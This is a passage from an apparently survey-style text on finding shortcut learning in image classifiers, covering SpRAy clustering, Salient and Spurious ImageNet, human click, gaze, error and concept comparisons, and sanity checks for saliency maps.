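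Real maps seldom form groups with no links between them. If C and D had a similarity of 0.1, the eigenvalues would be about 0, 0.08, 2.05, 3 and 3.07. Only the first is still exactly zero, but the third is much larger than the second. This jump is called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it is an estimate of the number of clusters, here two. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a cluster, using the eigenvectors of the small eigenvalues as coordinates. For the photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of the Laplacian, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images.

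In the last step, a person looks at maps and images from each cluster, often using t-SNE, which plots similar maps close together in two dimensions.

The eigengap works only if the groups are reasonably distinct. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data from four bell curves whose centres are 2 units apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4, the eigengap correctly indicates four groups. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the four curves overlap so much that no clear gap remains.

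### Horses and source tags

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises local patterns in the image and passes the summary to a support vector machine. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet. They were about equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%.

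The maps told them apart. Those of the Fisher vector classifier fell into four clusters:

- the horse, often with its rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other parts of a riding competition
- a source tag in wide photographs

Clustering the neural network's maps produced a single connected cluster, and so did clustering the photographs themselves. The tag was on about a fifth of the horse photographs, many of which came from the same online collection. The tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominated the maps of the classifier that used it.

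The researchers then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, whereas the network's prediction barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier predicted a horse. It also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, so the effect was not limited to the edited images.

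This is strong evidence that the tag was a shortcut, but weaker evidence that SpRAy can discover shortcuts, because the researchers already knew about the tag from reading individual heatmaps.

They also show that clusters don't always match reasons one-to-one. The classifier used the tag in two of the clusters, but the maps fell into separate groups because the tag's position in the resized map depends on the shape of the photograph. A person has to recognise that it is the same tag. The first cluster has the opposite problem, because a horse and its rider are in nearly the same place and the cluster would look much the same whether the classifier needed both or only one of them.

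The neural network found every horse in the group of photographs with the tallest and narrowest bounding boxes, which included many horses jumping over hurdles. Its LRP maps marked the horses, seen from the front in mid-jump, and the riders' knees rather than the hurdles. The Fisher vector classifier's maps did mark the hurdles. If LRP is right, the two models succeeded on the same photographs for different reasons. Their predictions alone could not have shown this, and someone who compared the network's success with and without hurdles might have concluded that it used them.

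### The padding around aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing anything odd about how the neural network recognised aeroplanes. But the eigenvalues for this class had several unusually large gaps between them, and in one small cluster the heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image.

The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had shrunk each training photograph and filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at its border. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue strips above and below the photograph. The network had apparently learned to associate these strips with aeroplanes.

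To check this, the researchers made the photographs square in other ways and measured the change in the network's aeroplane score. Filling the added strips with random noise lowered the score most. A random plain colour lowered it less, and sky blue lowered it less still, though in two examples sky blue raised it slightly. Mirroring the photograph at its edges or cropping it to a square also lowered the average score.

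They repeated the test on photographs without aeroplanes. Plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. On average, the effect was stronger for about 3,800 wide photographs, which need strips at the top and bottom, than for about 900 upright ones, which need them at the sides. This difference fits the explanation well, because the sky is usually above and below an aeroplane in flight. It would be hard to explain if the network had merely reacted badly to unfamiliar images.

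The padding was only part of how the network recognised aeroplanes. On average, the relevance scores for this class were concentrated on the aeroplanes themselves, which may be why nobody had noticed the strips of padding. A model can rely on the object itself in most images and still have a shortcut that affects its decisions in some.

The researchers ranked the 20 classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue to decide where to look first. This eigenvalue is low when a class's maps come close to splitting into separate groups. "Horse" came first for the Fisher vector classifier, and "aeroplane" came third for the neural network.

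This ranking is better at finding shortcuts that a model uses for only some images of a class. The Fisher vector classifier also recognised aeroplanes by a plain background in the upper half of the photograph, and anything that interrupted the background, including parts of the aeroplane, received negative scores. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this in the t-SNE plot, but less clearly in the eigenvalues. If a model uses the same shortcut for every image, all the maps may end up in one cluster, with no gap to make them stand out.

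### Larger datasets and deeper layers

Looking at every class is feasible for PASCAL VOC but much harder for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) note in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that earlier applications of SpRAy mostly used sets of a few hundred images and still required a lot of manual work. They automated more of the process and applied it to ImageNet, the Adience face dataset and the ISIC 2019 skin lesion dataset.

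They distinguish the shortcuts they were looking for from backdoors, which an attacker plants on purpose. Suppose some of the handwritten digits in a training set are blue. If the shortcut is accidental, all the blue digits might be genuine eights, so the model can use either the colour or the shape. To plant a backdoor, an attacker colours digits of every other kind blue and labels them as eights, so only the colour explains the label. A blue three among the eights is an outlier, and some methods detect backdoors by looking for such outliers. Accidental shortcuts are harder to find because a blue eight looks like a normal member of its class, and because its colour influences the model less when the shape points to the same answer.

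After finding an artefact, Anders and colleagues could add it to images of all classes and continue training, so that it no longer helped to predict any one label. They could instead suppress its signal inside the network. Whether to do either depends on what people expect of the model. Anders and colleagues note that telling a shortcut from a harmless feature often takes expert knowledge.

Clustering can also use more than pixel heatmaps, which can't separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as the texture and colour of a background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a variant of LRP called concept relevance propagation, which sends relevance backwards only through selected channels of a layer. Each channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same kind of pattern. If one channel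 responds to mouths and another to watermarks, the method can produce a separate map for each.

SpRAy can cluster the relevance scores from a deeper layer directly. People can't read these scores as a picture, but the clusters may separate features that overlap in the image. The approach relies on the layer's channels corresponding to features people would recognise, which is often only roughly true.

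### A test with known shortcuts

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, with concept relevance propagation, on models whose shortcuts they knew. They mainly wanted to compare ways of correcting such models. Many of these methods require each image to be labeled for whether it contains the spurious feature, and the researchers wanted to know if SpRAy could supply these labels.

They used five kinds of images, each with two classes. For each of four kinds, they made two datasets of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class had the value of the spurious feature typical of that class. In the asymmetric version, this was true of only one class, and the other was split evenly between the feature's values. The smallest groups, in which the spurious feature pointed to the wrong class, contained 10 images. The fifth kind, images of ovarian follicles, kept the natural correlation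 between a follicle's size and its stage of development.

| Images | Spurious feature | Versions with usable labels | Accuracy of the labels by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | Brightness of the background | Both | 82–100% |
| Faces, smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | Symmetric only | 20–99% |
| Faces, blond or not | Gender | Neither | – |
| Tissue, healthy or cancerous | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | Asymmetric only | 65–100% |
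| Ovarian follicles, two stages | Size of the follicle | The only version | 63–97% |

SpRAy therefore produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets, but only the labels for the squares were consistently accurate. The lowest figure in the table is for the smiling faces dataset, which contained 10 faces that weren't smiling but had a bold watermark. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to pick out 30 faces as belonging to this group, but only 6 of them did.

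Even these results took a lot of manual work. The researchers tried four automatic clustering algorithms, which almost never gave usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. They then drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. Plots made with UMAP instead of t-SNE separated the groups more sharply but tended to break the largest one into pieces, which could mislead someone who didn't know how many groups to expect.

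The choice of layer mattered most. For the squares, a layer in the middle of the network separated bright backgrounds from dark ones better than a layer near the end. For the other datasets, one of the last layers usually worked best. Readable heatmaps did not reliably produce good clusters. Some of the clearest maps of faces led to poor clusters, and some less clear maps of squares led to good ones. Delzer and Bender knew which feature they were looking for when they adjusted these settings, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reached the same results.

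Poor labels sometimes made the later correction of the model less effective or even harmful. One correction method trains a model to be less sensitive to the spurious feature. On the follicles, it raised average accuracy across the four groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. The labels may not explain all of this difference, since the same method also gave inconsistent results on the squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect.

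The test was much harder than the one with the horses. In PASCAL VOC, a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. In the smiling-faces dataset, every image had a watermark, which varied only in opacity, and the smallest groups had just 10 images each. Delzer and Bender obtained two clearly separate clusters when half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits were red and the rest were white. SpRAy seems to need enough examples of a shortcut for their maps to form a group, so it can easily miss rare shortcuts, including those that affect only a few patients in a medical dataset.

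Some of the failures might count as successes for a different purpose. In one of the tissue datasets, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar covering part of the picture. The bar occurred only in images of healthy tissue, so the model could have learned to use it. Among the blond and non-blond faces, clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. Neither grouping helped to label the intended feature, but both would have been useful to an analyst looking for unknown shortcuts. The researchers had no correct labels for the bar or the background colour, so they could not measure how much either affected the predictions.

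Gender was also the hardest feature to locate. A model may infer it from hair, eyebrows, make-up, the chin or a beard, and the map can mark different parts of the face in different photographs. A colour cast has no particular location. Features like these can strongly influence a model without giving its maps a distinctive shape.

### Labelling a network's internal features

Another way to avoid annotating every image is to ask people about the features inside a network. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used the neurons in the layer just before the output. A class score is a weighted sum of these neurons' activations, so Singla and Feizi measured a neuron's importance for a class by multiplying its average activation by its weight. They selected the five most important neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes.

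They took the neurons from a robust ResNet-50, a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. The neurons of such networks often respond to things people can recognise. For each neuron, five crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. The altered images helped when a heatmap covered several things. In one example, the heatmap covered a cougar and wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

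The workers decided whether each feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi called a feature core if most workers chose the main object, and spurious if most chose either of the other two. Of the 1,160 features, 160 were spurious, and these affected 93 of the 232 classes. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five features were spurious.

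The researchers then applied each label to the 65 images in the class's training set that activated the neuron most. To check this, they asked workers to compare the five images with the highest activation among the 65 to the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both sets. The researchers ended up with a dataset of 52,521 images with maps of core or spurious regions, although people had looked at only a small fraction of the images.

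*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. It reports that 630 of the 5,000 features were spurious. At least one spurious feature appeared in 357 classes, and all five features were spurious in 15 classes. The labels applied slightly less well to larger sets of images than they had before. Those sets passed the check for 87% of the spurious features and 96% of the core ones.

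Singla and Feizi used the maps to add noise to either kind of region and measure how much accuracy a model lost. They preferred noise to black patches, since a model might fail on a blacked-out image simply because it had never seen one. Their clearest example is "drake", the male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Mild noise in any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while the same noise in a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise in some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some core region.

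The network could be highly accurate on clean images of a class and still fail on many of them when noise was added to the spurious regions. Without noise, it recognised every triumphal arch and every ostrich in the relevant images. With heavy noise in the spurious regions, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

Across all classes, however, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks don't distinguish between the two. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) argued that the noise tests don't show whether a spurious feature is harmful, meaning that it is enough on its own for a model to predict the class. A duck detector that works a little better when the water is free of noise is less worrying than one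 that reports a duck in any image with water.

Neuhaus and colleagues searched for such harmful features in all 1,000 classes. They also started from the weighted activations of a robust network but looked for directions in which the images of a class vary most, using principal component analysis. The score of class k is then a sum of contributions from these components:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + a constant

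This can isolate a feature present in only some of the images. For "hummingbird", one component corresponded to a bird feeder, visible in 15% of the training images, and another to parts of a feeder, visible in a further 15%.

For each of the 128 components with the most variation in a class, the researchers altered a plain grey image to increase the component's contribution. If the result showed a feeder but no bird, and the network still confidently classified the image as a hummingbird, the feeder was probably harmful. A machine-learning researcher looked at the ten components per class with the most confident predictions, along with training images and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours overall. After a second person removed the doubtful cases, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

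The researchers then searched the web for real photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Four ImageNet models labelled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds. They did so even when there were bees on the feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The photographs form a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, which other researchers can use to test their models.

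These photographs are better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy after adding noise, because they are realistic and the object is absent. They also show that the problem isn't confined to the robust network in which the researchers found the features. But the researchers used the components to find the photographs, so they show that a feeder alone can make a model predict a hummingbird, but not how often a typical feeder would.

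The totals of 357 and 233 affected classes were counted under different rules. In Salient ImageNet, a feature counts as spurious if it isn't part of the object, even if the model also needs the object to make its prediction. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for features that could produce a confident prediction on their own. Both searches were limited to a few candidates per class. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among the fourth and fifth most important neurons than among the first three, so a longer list would probably have revealed others. They also warn that people may not recognise features such as gender or race from heatmaps and altered images, however many neurons they inspect.

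## Other records of human reasoning: gaze, clicks, errors and concepts

Object outlines don't record what people use to recognise an object, such as a dog's face or the ice rink around a hockey puck. Some researchers have tried to capture human reasoning more closely by recording which parts of an image people choose to show someone else, where people look, which images they get wrong, and which concepts they group together.

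### Clicks

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) describes Clicktionary, an online game for two people who could not talk to each other. One player marked parts of a photograph, and these parts appeared on the other player's blank canvas until that player could name the object. A player who wants a quick answer should mark the most useful parts first, so for a dog they would probably mark the face. The researchers averaged the marks from all pairs into a map for each image.

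Pairing players was difficult, and the two-player game produced maps for only a few hundred images. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the second player with a neural network to make a new game, ClickMe. A player saw an ImageNet photograph labelled with its category and painted over the most informative parts. The network received only small patches around the painted parts. The round ended when the right category was among the network's top five guesses, or after 7 seconds. Faster rounds earned more points, and high scorers won prizes. The 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, or about 2.4 maps per image. They mostly painted the faces of animals, even snakes, and favoured parts of objects such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

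ClickMe players might have learned what helps a network instead of what helps a person, but their maps correlated strongly with the Clicktionary maps of the same images, which suggests this was not a serious problem. Linsley and colleagues also kept the maps from the 47% of rounds in which the network ran out of time, so the collection isn't limited to parts the network could use.

They then tested whether people can recognize a picture from the painted parts alone. They showed 120 participants pictures with only some pixels revealed and gave them about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. For half of the participants, the pixels were chosen using ClickMe maps, and for the rest, using maps of what draws people's attention when they look at a picture without any task. With the ClickMe maps, accuracy peaked when 40% of the important area was visible, which was 6% of the picture,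 whereas with the other maps it peaked only when the whole picture was visible.

Clicks record only indirectly how someone recognises an object, because the player already knows the category from the caption and paints what they believe would help somebody else. If the background helped them without their noticing, they will leave it out. In some other games, players sharpen parts of a blurred image to answer a question about it. This records what they wanted to see before they knew the answer, although some of the parts they sharpen may turn out to be useless.

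### Accuracy and agreement with clicks

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the ClickMe maps with plain gradient maps from 84 ImageNet networks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by importance and measures how similar the two rankings are. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. To measure how closely people agree with each other, they split the players into two random groups 1,000 times and correlated the groups' average maps, which gave an average correlation of 0.66. They divided each network's correlation by this number, so a score of 100% means the network agreed with people as closely as the two groups agreed with each other.

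No network came near that. The best, DenseNet121, reached 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext was the most accurate, at 85.8%, but its agreement score was only 22%, the same as that of BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Fel and colleagues suggest that the newer networks may have surpassed people at the task or may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, but the scores can't show which.

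The scores are also low compared with a simple baseline that uses the average of all the ClickMe maps for every image. The average works as a baseline because players tend to paint near the middle of the picture, and only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher. The other half may still have relied on the object, because the scattered pixels of a gradient map match a smoothly painted area poorly even when most of them are in the right place. Noisier gradients in the newer networks could therefore explain some of the decline in scores as accuracy rises.

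Another of the researchers' experiments avoids this problem because it needs no saliency map from the network. In it, 199 people and the networks judged whether pictures contained an animal when between 1% and 100% of the important pixels were visible. The researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels appeared. Here too, the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to resemble people less, and BagNet33 resembled them most. This makes it less likely that the trend is only a side effect of using gradients. But a network trained on whole photographs has had little exposure to fragments on a scrambled background, so it might differ from people here for reasons that don't apply to ordinary photographs.

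In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) later found the same decline in a larger and newer set of networks. They used a public library of hundreds of image classifiers from the previous decade, including EVA-02 from 2023. About 30% of the classifiers matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per image. The researchers smoothed the gradients before comparing them with the ClickMe maps. Agreement was highest for a robust ResNet, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps, and dropped sharply for more accurate networks.

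A robust network may have come first because of how it was trained. Robust training makes a network less sensitive to slight changes in individual pixels, and a gradient measures that sensitivity. The training could therefore make the gradient map look more human without changing which parts of the image the network needs.

A network's training goals, and not only its accuracy, can affect how well it agrees with people. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 versions of one network with the same design and data but different mixtures of two goals, predicting the label and learning what images in general look like. An intermediate mixture agreed best with the ClickMe maps and in five other comparisons with people, including one of errors. Thomas Serre co-wrote all of these ClickMe studies, so a replication by an unconnected group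 would be valuable.

### Gaze

An eye tracker records where people look while they do a task, without asking them what they think is important. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 students as they looked at 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. In the Social task, 27 students picked someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. In the Describe task, the other 22 described the whole scene.

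The researchers trained four models to write captions for the same two tasks. Each model had an encoder, which turns the photograph into a grid of 196 positions, and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design in which all positions exchange information. The decoder was either an LSTM, an older kind of text network, or a Transformer, the kind behind most current language models. For every word, the decoder gives each position an attention weight, which determines how much that position contributes to the choice of word. The researchers averaged these weights over the caption to get a map of the model's attention across the photograph.

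They correlated each map with every student's gaze, again using rankings, and divided the result by the average correlation between two students. That average was only 0.272 in the Social task and 0.248 in the Describe task, so the students did not agree closely. The last two columns below give the scores after the researchers statistically removed people's general tendency to look at the middle.

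| Map | Social | Describe | Social, without centre bias | Describe, without centre bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN encoder, LSTM decoder | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT encoder, LSTM decoder | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN encoder, Transformer decoder | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT encoder, Transformer decoder | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D, a large pretrained model | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
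| Qwen3.5 9B, a large pretrained model | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| Average gaze on the other 199 photographs | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

Among the four trained models, the choice of decoder explained 43% of the variance in the scores, and the choice of encoder explained 9%. But the two decoders also differed in size and depth, so decoder type may not be the cause.

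The last two rows help in interpreting the high scores. In the Describe task, a map that ignored the photograph did better than all four trained models. In the Social task, outlines of the people did better than every model, which makes sense because the students had to look at people to do the task. Object outlines are therefore sometimes a good record of human attention. All four trained models still agreed with gaze after centre bias was removed, so their maps contain information about the particular photograph, but less than the raw scores suggest.

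The LSTM maps were also almost flat. The students concentrated their gaze on the equivalent of about 18 of the 196 positions in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task, whereas the LSTM decoders spread their weights over about 195. A flat map can score well because a rank correlation uses only the order of the positions. If the decoder gives a face a weight of 0.0052 and the sky 0.0050, the face ranks higher, even though the decoder draws on both almost equally. The maps average the weights over a caption, and the weights for individual words may be less even.

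The LSTM decoders also changed their attention less between tasks than people did. The correlation between the two tasks' maps of the same photograph was 0.66 for the students and about 0.75 for the LSTM decoders. It was about 0.35 for the Transformer decoders, whose attention changed more than the students' did. Which model is most similar to people therefore depends on whether the researcher compares location, concentration or response to the task.

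Attention weights may not faithfully show what a model relies on, even though they are part of its calculation. A weight shows how much the decoder draws on a position but not what information it takes from there, and in a vision transformer each position already contains information from the others. A Transformer decoder also has many sets of weights, called heads. Christian and colleagues reported the head that best matched gaze, out of 32 in their own models and 784 in Molmo. They chose the head on some photographs and scored it on others, so choosing the best of many heads did not inflate the scores. The other heads also affect the caption, so Molmo's high score shows that one head's weights resemble human gaze, but not that the model relies mainly on that head.

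### Asking a model where people look

A second study from 2026 compares gaze with heatmaps built from points that a model returns. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded the gaze of ten students as they looked at 33 scenes, such as streets and corridors, for 10 seconds each. The students expected to choose their favourite and least favourite pictures afterwards. The researchers then gave each scene to GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts text and images. It returned 20 to 25 weighted points per scene, which a script blurred into a heatmap. The average correlation with the students' combined gaze was 0.52 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for Gemini Pro, 0.51 for Gemini Flash and 0.43 for Claude.

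Wang and Vallejo call the results "risk heatmaps", but their prompt asked GPT-4o to predict where many people would look in 10 seconds of free viewing, so the heatmaps are forecasts of human gaze. GPT-4o can put a point on a face because it has learned that people look at faces, but the face might have no influence on its answer if someone asked whether the street was safe to cross. To find out, a researcher would have to ask that question, then cover the face and ask again.

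The prompt also supplied part of the answer, by telling the model to give the highest weights to things like faces, people, vehicles and hazards, and to favour the centre slightly. The study has no comparison with a fixed map of the centre, which did well in the captioning study, so it's hard to tell how much the models contributed beyond following these instructions. The correlation of 0.52 also doesn't mean that GPT-4o did better than the captioning models, whose raw correlations were at most 0.24, because Wang and Vallejo compared each heatmap with the average gaze of ten people, which is much less noisy than one person's.

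### Errors

Researchers can also compare a model with people by checking whether they get the same images wrong. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure for this called error consistency. Two deciders who are usually right will agree on most images for that reason alone, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the proportion of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the proportion expected if their errors were independent. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 0 means the errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative κ means they overlap less.

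Suppose a person is right on 90 of 100 images, a model is right on 80, and they are either both right or both wrong on 80. Then c_exp = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23. The table shows the number of images for each combination of right and wrong answers, with the number expected by chance in brackets.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 (72) | 15 (18) |
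| Person wrong | 5 (8) | 5 (2) |

The person and the model share five errors, compared with the two expected by chance. Their κ could not have reached 1, because their accuracies differ and they must therefore disagree on some images. They can match on at most 90 images, which gives a maximum κ of 0.62.

Error consistency needs no saliency map, so it avoids unfaithful explanations. But it shows only whether two deciders differ, not why. It also doesn't compare their wrong answers. If a person calls a wolf a dog and the model calls it a teapot, the image counts as a match because both are wrong. An image also counts as a match when both are right for different reasons. A person and the classifier that relied on the source tag would agree on every tagged photograph of a horse. The shortcut would show up only in images where it led to a mistake, and even then someone would have to work out what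 the mistakes had in common.

The measure also becomes less useful as models improve. A model that makes no errors scores 0 against anyone who makes some, because there are no errors to share. One solution is to use distorted images that are hard for both people and models, like those in the benchmark Chang Ortega and colleagues used.

Error consistency and the other records can give opposite results. In their 2025 article, Linsley and colleagues cite evidence that networks' errors became more human-like as their accuracy increased, but in their own results, agreement with clicks got worse. Christian and colleagues found that convolutional encoders matched gaze better than vision transformers did, but they cite earlier work in which vision transformers matched human errors better. These findings are compatible, just as two students can miss the same exam questions while using different methods,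 or use the same method and miss different questions.

### Concepts

Mistaking an oak for a maple is more understandable than mistaking an elephant for a mushroom, but a right-or-wrong score counts them the same. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare a model's confusions with an existing human-written hierarchy of concepts, such as a dictionary's word relations or a classification of diseases. The hierarchy is an agreed description of how the subject is organised, rather than a record of people doing the task. They assume that a model tends to confuse things it represents as similar.

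The method starts with the probability that the model gives each class for one image. It then adds these up through the hierarchy, so the probability of "flower" is the sum for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. Boggust and colleagues define three metrics on the result:

- Abstraction match is the amount of uncertainty that disappears when moving up a level. They measure uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ v log v, where v is the probability of each concept at that level, and average the difference over all the images.
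- Concept co-confusion is how much a model hesitates between two particular concepts. It is the entropy of the pair's probabilities divided by the highest possible value, so it is 0.97 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 but 0.47 for 0.9 and 0.1.
- Subgraph preference is how often the most probable concept in one part of the hierarchy beats the most probable one in another part, for example specific answers against general ones.

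Their main image example uses ResNet20, a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader concepts. They show three images for which the network splits its probability roughly 60/20/20. The abstraction match results below assume that the split is exact and that the shark gets the 60% in the second image.

| The network hesitates between | Entropy over classes | Entropy over broader concepts | Uncertainty removed |
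|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale and dolphin | 0.95 | 0.67 | 29% |
| Three classes from unrelated concepts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |

The network confidently classified the first image as a tree and was uncertain only about the species. The second image shows that a low match isn't always due to a flaw in the model. CIFAR-100 puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. This grouping is biologically correct, but the animals look much the same in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. For the third image, Boggust and colleagues suggest that the network may have grouped elephants and mushrooms by their grey colour. That is plausible, but the probabilities don't show whether it did. Testing it would mean changing the colour and seeing whether the confusion went away.

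Across the whole test set, the network settled on a single class or a single broader concept in nearly half of its decisions, and these included only 18% of its mistakes. It spread its probability over at least four separate concepts in almost a quarter of its decisions, and these included half of its mistakes. Most of the mistakes were therefore not mix-ups between neighbouring classes. The concept "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty about babies, boys, girls, men and women, but one of the two vehicle concepts removed little. The researchers attribute this to CIFAR-100's hierarchy, which allows exactly five classes per concept and so splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups.

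They also tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, on sentences with a missing occupation or place. An earlier benchmark, which used one specific and one general answer, had shown only a slight preference for the specific one. When they compared answers across the whole hierarchy, the larger version of BERT preferred a specific answer in more than 80% of cases on every task. But for occupations, it preferred a correct answer at any level to a wrong occupation only about 1% of the time. This figure makes the model look worse than it is, because the metric compares the highest probability among the correct answers with the highest among the wrong ones, and there are many more wrong occupations, which gives them more chances to include the highest.

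Three language-model researchers who tried the software noticed that a model often confused unrelated occupations, such as lawyer and painter. The model also gave some probability to "professional" in all 4,994 sentences. One researcher suspected that this came from training-data phrases like "is a professional", where the word is not an occupation. In another case study, four medical experts used the method on hospital records instead of a model and found that the diagnosis codes did not always follow the World Health Organization's classification.

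The method is weakest when a model is confident. Abstraction match can distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, but it can miss a shortcut that produces confident mistakes. If a classifier is certain of "horse" because of a source tag, there is no uncertainty to analyse. If it is equally certain when the tag is on a picture of a car, its decision still falls into the group that settled on a single class, which Boggust and colleagues count as agreeing with human concepts.

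### Disagreement between people as a ceiling

All four records contain disagreement between people, although a concept hierarchy hides it by fixing one answer.

| Record | What it captures | What researchers compare it with | Measured agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Parts that people think would help someone recognise the object | Gradient map | Correlation of 0.66 between two halves of the players |
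| Gaze | Where people look during a task | Attention weights | Correlation of 0.25 to 0.27 between two people |
| Errors | Which images people get wrong | Which images the model gets wrong | κ of about 0.39 |
| Concepts | How a field or a dictionary organises its subject | The model's probabilities | None, because there is one agreed hierarchy |

A raw score means little without the last column. For example, a gaze correlation of 0.24 is only slightly below the correlation between two people doing the same task. The click and gaze correlations can't be compared with each other, because averaging over a group cancels out much of the individual variation.

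Dividing by human agreement is a sensible correction, but a model can score above 100%. If each person's gaze map is a shared pattern plus random variation, and two people's maps correlate at r, a perfect map of the shared pattern would correlate with each person's map at √r, because only one of the two maps contains random variation. In the Social task, two people's maps correlate at 0.272, so the maximum is √0.272, or 0.52, which is 192% of the agreement between two people. The best of the four captioning models had a correlation of 0.24, which is 89% of the agreement between two people but only 46% of the maximum. By the same reasoning, the limit for the ClickMe scores is about 135%. These figures are approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations and the studies used rankings.

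A model can also be tested on whether its uncertainty matches the disagreement among people. The CIFAR-10H dataset records the distribution of people's labels for each image. If 60% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, a model that is 99% sure of "cat" gives the most popular answer but is far more certain than people are as a group. Chang Ortega and colleagues measure the match with cross-entropy, where lower is better. Comparing two independent groups of people gives a score of 0.55, and a score of zero is impossible on any image that people label differently.

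Treating disagreement as random variation can hide real differences in how people reason. If half of the players recognise a musician by the face and the other half by the violin, the average map marks both, although no player used both. A network that relied only on the violin would get a middling score against that map, even though it used the same cue as half of the players.

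## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Comparing saliency maps with clicks or gaze can't distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the map. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing in advance a feature for the model to rely on. They add the feature, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, to the training images of one class so that it predicts the label. They confirm that the trained model uses the feature, then check whether explanations reveal it. Delzer and Bender tested clustering on such datasets, but the design works equally well for single maps.

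### Scrambling a network's weights

An older check needs no planted shortcut. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so a map that shows how the network decides should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. For a model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so any change in the weights changes the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on deep networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised all the weights at once, then cumulatively, layer by layer, and then one layer at a time with the others left alone. In a second test, they compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels.

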